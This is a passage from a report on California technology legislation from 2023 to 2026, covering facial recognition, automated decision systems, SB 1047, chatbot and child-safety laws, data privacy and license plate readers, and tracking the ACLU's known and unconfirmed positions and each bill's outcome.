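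The ACLU had stopped both of Ting's bills but could not restore its own ban. That left California with only a few narrow restrictions on police facial recognition, such as a rule against using it with the cameras in a speed enforcement pilot program.

### Automated decisions and large AI models

None of these four bills reached Newsom in a form on which the ACLU had taken a position. He acted on several other technology bills in 2024, but the ACLU's positions on those bills and on the session's two main bills on automated decisions are unconfirmed. The 2023 agenda covers only sponsored bills, so a bill's absence from it doesn't mean the ACLU was neutral. Committee analyses list each bill's supporters and opponents, so they can be used to check the ACLU's positions.

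Legislators' interests changed quickly in these two years. The Assembly privacy committee received 22 AI bills in 2024, up from three in 2023, while its law enforcement bills fell from eight to three. If the ACLU worked on more AI bills after 2023, the larger number of such bills may be part of the reason.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan wrote both main bills on automated decisions. AB 331 would have set rules for developing and using automated decision tools. The Assembly Appropriations Committee held it on May 18, 2023, and it formally died the following January, according to LegiPlex. AB 2930, in 2024, would have applied to systems that were a substantial factor in "consequential decisions", meaning those that materially affect people's lives. It was meant to make their use transparent, accountable and fair. It passed the Assembly but died in the Senate, and AB 1018 covered the same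 subject in 2025.

Two narrower bills became law. AB 302, signed in 2023, required the state to inventory the high-risk automated systems its agencies used. SB 1120, signed in 2024, required health insurers to have a doctor or other licensed professional make any decision to deny care as medically unnecessary.

SB 1047, by Senator Wiener, would have required developers of the most advanced and expensive AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. It also proposed whistleblower protections, enforcement by the attorney general and a public computing cluster for AI. Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He said it could give the public "a false sense of security" by regulating large models while ignoring risks from smaller ones, according to Byte Back (2024).

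EFF also opposed SB 1047. It supported the computing cluster but argued that speculative disasters were distracting from harms AI was already causing, and that the bill relied on developers to certify their own compliance (EFF, 2024). EFF had worked with the ACLU on AB 793 and AB 1814, but that doesn't show that the ACLU also opposed SB 1047. Wiener's perfect ACLU score doesn't show the group's position on the bill either, since he had often voted against the ACLU on privacy in 2019.

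### Privacy signals and children's online safety

AB 3048, by Assemblymember Josh Lowenthal, would have required web browsers and mobile operating systems to include a setting that tells businesses not to sell or share the user's data. It addressed the ACLU's 2019 complaint that people had to opt out one company at a time. Newsom vetoed the bill on September 20, 2024. He wrote that no major mobile operating system offered such a setting and that developers should address the design questions before regulators did. EFF, which supported the bill, replied that consumers could not wait for companies to act voluntarily.

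Two other bills concerned children. Newsom signed SB 976, by Senator Nancy Skinner, which required social media platforms to give parents control over certain features, with the controls on by default. It also directed the attorney general to write rules by January 2027, including rules on how platforms should establish a user's age. AB 3080, by Assemblymember Juan Alanis, would have extended an existing law to pornographic websites. That law requires sellers of certain products to take reasonable steps to check that buyers are old enough. The Senate Appropriations Committee held the bill.

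EFF opposed both SB 976 and AB 3080, for reasons the ACLU may not share. It argued that websites would have to collect more personal information from everyone to check children's ages. It also said that SB 976 would burden online speech, and that AB 3080's unclear definition of sexually explicit material could keep young people, especially LGBTQ youth, from lawful content.

| Bill | Year | ACLU position | Outcome |
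|---|---|---|---|
| AB 793, reverse warrants | 2023 | Co-sponsored | Stalled in Senate Judiciary |
| AB 1034, body camera facial recognition ban | 2023 | Sponsored | Text replaced in 2024; ban died |
| AB 642, facial recognition standards | 2023 | Opposed | Held in Assembly Appropriations |
| AB 1814, limits on facial recognition matches | 2024 | Opposed | Held in Senate Appropriations |
| AB 331, automated decisions | 2023 | Unconfirmed | Held in Assembly Appropriations |
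| AB 2930, automated decisions | 2024 | Unconfirmed | Died in the Senate |
| SB 1047, large AI models | 2024 | Unconfirmed | Vetoed |
| AB 3048, opt-out signals | 2024 | Unconfirmed | Vetoed |
| SB 976, children's social media | 2024 | Unconfirmed | Signed |
| AB 3080, age checks | 2024 | Unconfirmed | Held in Senate Appropriations |

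## Automated decisions, chatbots and sensitive data, 2025 and 2026

California legislators passed major bills on workplace AI, chatbots and children's online safety in 2025 and 2026, but the ACLU said very little about technology in its legislative updates for those years. The only technology proposal in them is a 2025 bill on weaponized robots, which the group opposed. Its positions on the other technology bills discussed here are unconfirmed. This section includes those bills to show what the Legislature was working on while the ACLU put other subjects first.

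### Immigration, policing and housing came first

ACLU California Action posted "Three Ways to Defend and Protect Californians from the Trump Administration" in its Substack newsletter on January 22, 2025. As of April 2026 it had posted nothing there since, and none of its few earlier posts recapped a legislative year.

Its 2025 recap appeared in print, on page 11 of the ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU News Fall 2025* (2025). That makes three year-end recaps since 2018, counting the emails of 2020 and 2021. It covers six bills. The group presented three as successes:

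- AB 1388, which it co-sponsored, bans agreements that keep police misconduct secret.
- AB 847 gives civilian oversight bodies access to sheriffs' misconduct files.
- SB 634 stops cities from outlawing aid to homeless people.

ACLU California Action planned to return to AB 690, a bill on flat-fee contracts for public defense lawyers, in 2026. It also fought AB 715, a bill against harassment in schools, because it thought the bill's broad wording would censor teachers and students.

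The robots bill comes last and gets two sentences, which don't give its number or author. The group said the bill would "enable weaponized robots to be used against members of the community", reported that it had stalled, and promised to keep opposing the technology. ACLU of Northern California's December email, *The Brief* (2025), had the subject line "Year-end wins" and covered court cases and local disputes, but no bill outcomes.

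Technology was no longer on the list of key bills in 2026. Alicia Benavidez, the group's director of legislative affairs, described four key bills in the ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU News Spring 2026* (2026). SB 1105 would limit how far state and local police can help federal agents. AB 2669 would make prosecutors consider the immigration consequences of plea deals. AB 1165 would require a state plan for affordable housing, and AB 2690 would protect taxpayers' right to sue the state. In May, ACLU California Action used its *Take Action* page to ask supporters to write to legislators about policing, voting rights and housing. In July, volunteers made 17 lobbying visits to legislators' district offices about housing, criminal justice, immigration detention, free speech and voting rights, according to the ACLU of Northern California.

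One of the ten bills in the two newsletter updates is about technology. Two of the 17 measures on the 2023 agenda were, but that agenda listed every measure the group sponsored, while the newsletters covered only selected bills. The group may have lobbied on some of the technology bills below without telling members.

The affiliates were still interested in technology. The front page of the fall 2025 newsletter had two stories on government surveillance. ACLU of Northern California was suing Sonoma County over more than 700 drone flights by building-code inspectors. It also sued Equity Residential, a large corporate landlord, and the technology company SmartRent. According to the affiliate, the companies made tenants accept digital locks, thermostat monitors and other devices, and appeared to use AI to profile tenants' behavior. The affiliate wants a court to rule that landlords cannot require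 tenants to give up their constitutional right to privacy in order to rent.

Lawsuits like these rely on existing rights, so they do not require a majority in the Legislature. That may have made them more attractive to the ACLU after its two 2023 technology bills failed. Trump's immigration policy had also turned surveillance into an immigration issue. SB 1105, for example, would bar police from investigating people who protest against immigration agents or document what they do. Readers can therefore miss work on surveillance when it is filed under an issue label such as "immigrant rights."

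### AB 1018 and automated decisions

The Northern California affiliate did take a clear position on automated decisions, but before a regulator. In June 2025 it joined a coalition letter to the California Privacy Protection Agency, which was writing rules for businesses that use such systems. ACLU of Northern California described three objections to the revised draft:

- The agency had narrowed its definition of automated decision-making, so fewer people would receive notice or be able to opt out.
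- It had removed decisions on bail, sentencing and parole.
- It had dropped a ban on processing personal information when the risks to consumers outweighed the benefits.

The ACLU was asking for tougher rules from an agency created by Proposition 24, which the ACLU had opposed in 2020. Its letter suggests the ACLU would have liked much of AB 1018, but the letter was about regulations and does not show that the ACLU took a position on the bill.

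AB 1018, Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan's successor to her AB 2930, covered automated decision systems used for "consequential decisions" in areas such as employment, housing, education and health care, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). It would have imposed duties on both the developers of these systems and the organizations using them, known as deployers. The 2025 version would have required developers to evaluate how well their systems performed. People affected by a decision would have received disclosures, a chance to correct errors and a right to appeal, and violators could have faced civil liability, according to the Orange County Business Council's *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (2026).

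The Service Employees International Union (SEIU) California and TechEquity Action, an advocacy group, sponsored AB 1018. Supporters, including the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, argued that the bill would reduce inaccurate and discriminatory decisions (*AB 1018 Letter of Support*, 2025). Business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce wrote to senators that it would raise costs for companies of every size and regulate lower-risk systems as well as the high-risk ones it was supposed to address (CalChamber, 2025). The Judicial Council of California, the state courts' policymaking body, also opposed the bill unless it was amended (*AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan), as amended July 17, 2025*, 2025).

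The Assembly passed AB 1018 50–16 in June 2025, and two Senate committees approved it 11–2 and 5–2, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 1018* (2025). But on September 12, in the session's final hours, Bauer-Kahan made it a two-year bill, possibly because she expected a veto. She said in her office's *1018 Legislative Update* (2025) that the pause would allow for "productive conversations with the Governor's office". LAist reported that more than 70 opponents were also waiting to talk.

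AB 1018 came off the Senate's inactive file on August 21, 2026, with amendments that narrowed it substantially. One amendment added an exemption related to HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. The California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* still lists the hospitals as opposed. Senators amended the bill again on August 28 and placed it in line for a final vote on August 30, according to FastDemocracy, a bill-tracking service. The Senate had not passed it when the session ended the next day.

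AB 1018 died at the deadline without reaching Newsom. CalMatters' *AB 1018* page labels the bill "In Progress" because the last action it records is from August 30.

### SB 7, SB 947 and workplace surveillance

Unions had more success with narrower bills about employment. Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 7, known as the No Robo Bosses Act, reached Newsom in 2025. It would have required employers to notify workers before using automated systems for decisions on matters such as pay, schedules, promotion and discipline. It would also have barred employers from relying on software alone to discipline or fire someone, and allowed workers to appeal. The state labor commissioner and public prosecutors would have enforced it.

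Newsom vetoed SB 7 on October 13, 2025, as BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 7* records. In his veto message, he agreed that unregulated systems could harm workers in some cases, but objected that the notice requirement was unfocused and would cover even harmless tools. He also wanted to see how the privacy agency's new rules worked before adding a law. The ACLU and its partners had called those rules too weak four months earlier.

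McNerney tried again in 2026 with SB 947, which covers firing and discipline. Employers may not base either decision solely on an AI system. If the employer relied mainly on the system, a person must review and corroborate its conclusion. Workers have a right to know that AI was used and can ask to see the data behind the decision, according to an article on Senator Jerry McNerney's *In The News* page. Newsom signed the bill on September 30, 2026.

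SB 947 focused on firing and discipline, which brought it closer to the law about specific misuse that Newsom had requested in 2025. He also had a political reason to sign the bill. Johnson (2026) reported in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that labor leaders had said his decisions on a package of nine AI bills would affect their support if he ran for president. He signed seven of the nine and vetoed two that would have protected health care workers.

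Two of the new laws, AB 1331 and AB 1883, concern workplace surveillance. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) announced a ban on employers using surveillance tools in bathrooms but does not specify which of the two bills contained it. Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Federation of Labor Unions, said the new workplace laws would "ensure human oversight over this technology, limit surveillance, and put workers first". Unions were prominent in the campaign, but that does not show whether the ACLU supported these laws.

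### Chatbots and children's online safety

On the day he vetoed SB 7, Newsom signed one bill on companion chatbots and vetoed a stricter one. Companion chatbots are AI systems designed to hold humanlike conversations and maintain a relationship with the user.

SB 243, by Senator Steve Padilla, became law. Companies that run chatbots must tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They must also have procedures to keep the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm and to refer users in danger to crisis services. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them to take a break at least every three hours and take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit images. People harmed by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

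AB 1064, by Bauer-Kahan, would originally have created a state board to regulate AI systems that children use. According to the Office of Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan (2025), it would have required safety assessments and parental consent, and banned the most dangerous products. Bauer-Kahan argued that chatbots were acting as children's friends or therapists, sometimes encouraging harmful behavior, while "parents are left in the dark".

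The final version left out the board and limited the chatbots directly. It would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm, violence or disordered eating, or of having sexually explicit conversations. A procedure for handling dangerous conversations, which satisfies SB 243, would not have been enough. Since a general-purpose chatbot can produce almost any kind of text, the bill's effect would have depended on how courts read "foreseeably capable". In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill was so broad it could unintentionally keep minors from using such products at all. He said he wanted to work with legislators on a new bill in 2026.

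Newsom also signed two bills about children's use of other online services. AB 56, also by Bauer-Kahan, requires social media platforms to show minors a warning about mental health risks. The warning appears when a minor first opens the platform each day, after three hours of use, and then every hour.

AB 1043, by Assemblymember Wicks, deals with how apps learn a user's age. The person who sets up a device for a child enters the child's age or birth date, and the operating system sends apps only an age range. Nobody has to upload an identity document, which addresses part of EFF's privacy objection to the 2024 child-safety bills. The system still shares age information with every app that requests it. Both laws take effect in 2027.

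As with the Age-Appropriate Design Code of 2022, the ACLU's earlier record on privacy and online speech is not enough to determine which of these four bills it would have supported. AB 56 raises a separate free speech question because it makes companies display a message written by the state.

### Selling personal data

In October 2025, Newsom signed Assemblymember Lowenthal's AB 566, which requires browsers to include a privacy opt-out setting starting in 2027. He had vetoed Lowenthal's broader proposal, AB 3048, in 2024. That bill would have required the same setting in mobile operating systems as well. Newsom signed many other technology bills in fall 2025 but vetoed six major ones, according to *California Tech Legislation Roundup* (Williams and Tobin-Miyaji, 2025).

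AB 1542, by Assemblymember Christopher Ward, would have banned the sale of sensitive personal information outright, going further than an opt-out setting, which only protects people who use it. His office's *2026 Introduced Legislation* (2026) described the bill as closing "a dangerous loophole" in the CCPA. On sales of sensitive data, it was stricter than the ACLU's own failed 2019 bill, which would only have required businesses to get permission before sharing data. Newsom vetoed AB 1542 in September 2026.

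The ACLU's position on AB 2564, a 2026 bill on personalized pricing, is also unconfirmed. In personalized pricing, a seller uses data about a customer to set that customer's price.

### License plate readers

Automated license plate readers are cameras that record the plate number, place and time of every passing vehicle. The ACLU helped pass a 2015 state law that bars California police from sharing the data with federal or out-of-state agencies. Many departments ignored the law, according to the ACLU of Northern California. San Francisco police reportedly let outside agencies run 1.6 million illegal searches between August 2024 and February 2025, at least 19 of them marked as related to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE).

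Senator Sabrina Cervantes's SB 274 would have strengthened the rules in 2025 by requiring police to delete most license plate data within 60 days and the state Department of Justice to audit how police used it. Newsom vetoed the bill, writing that police might not realize they needed a record until after 60 days, particularly in cold cases, and that the budget had no money for the audits.

By December 2025 the Northern California affiliate and EFF had sued San Jose, whose police operate nearly 500 of the cameras and keep the records for a year. The affiliate told its members that the two groups argue the state constitution requires police to get a warrant to search the database. A win would restrict searches but would not by itself impose the 60-day limit that Newsom rejected.

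| Bill | Year | ACLU position | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponized robots bill (number not given) | 2025 | Opposed | Stalled |
| AB 1018, automated decisions | 2025–2026 | Unconfirmed | Died in the Senate |
| SB 7, automated decisions at work | 2025 | Unconfirmed | Vetoed |
| SB 947, AI in firing and discipline | 2026 | Unconfirmed | Signed |
| AB 1331 and AB 1883, workplace surveillance | 2026 | Unconfirmed | Signed |
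| SB 243, chatbot safety procedures | 2025 | Unconfirmed | Signed |
| AB 1064, limits on chatbots for children | 2025 | Unconfirmed | Vetoed |
| AB 56, social media warnings | 2025 | Unconfirmed | Signed |
| AB 1043, age signals | 2025 | Unconfirmed | Signed |
| AB 566, browser opt-out setting | 2025 | Unconfirmed | Signed |
| AB 1542, sale of sensitive data | 2026 | Unconfirmed | Vetoed |
| SB 274, license plate readers | 2025 | Unconfirmed | Vetoed |
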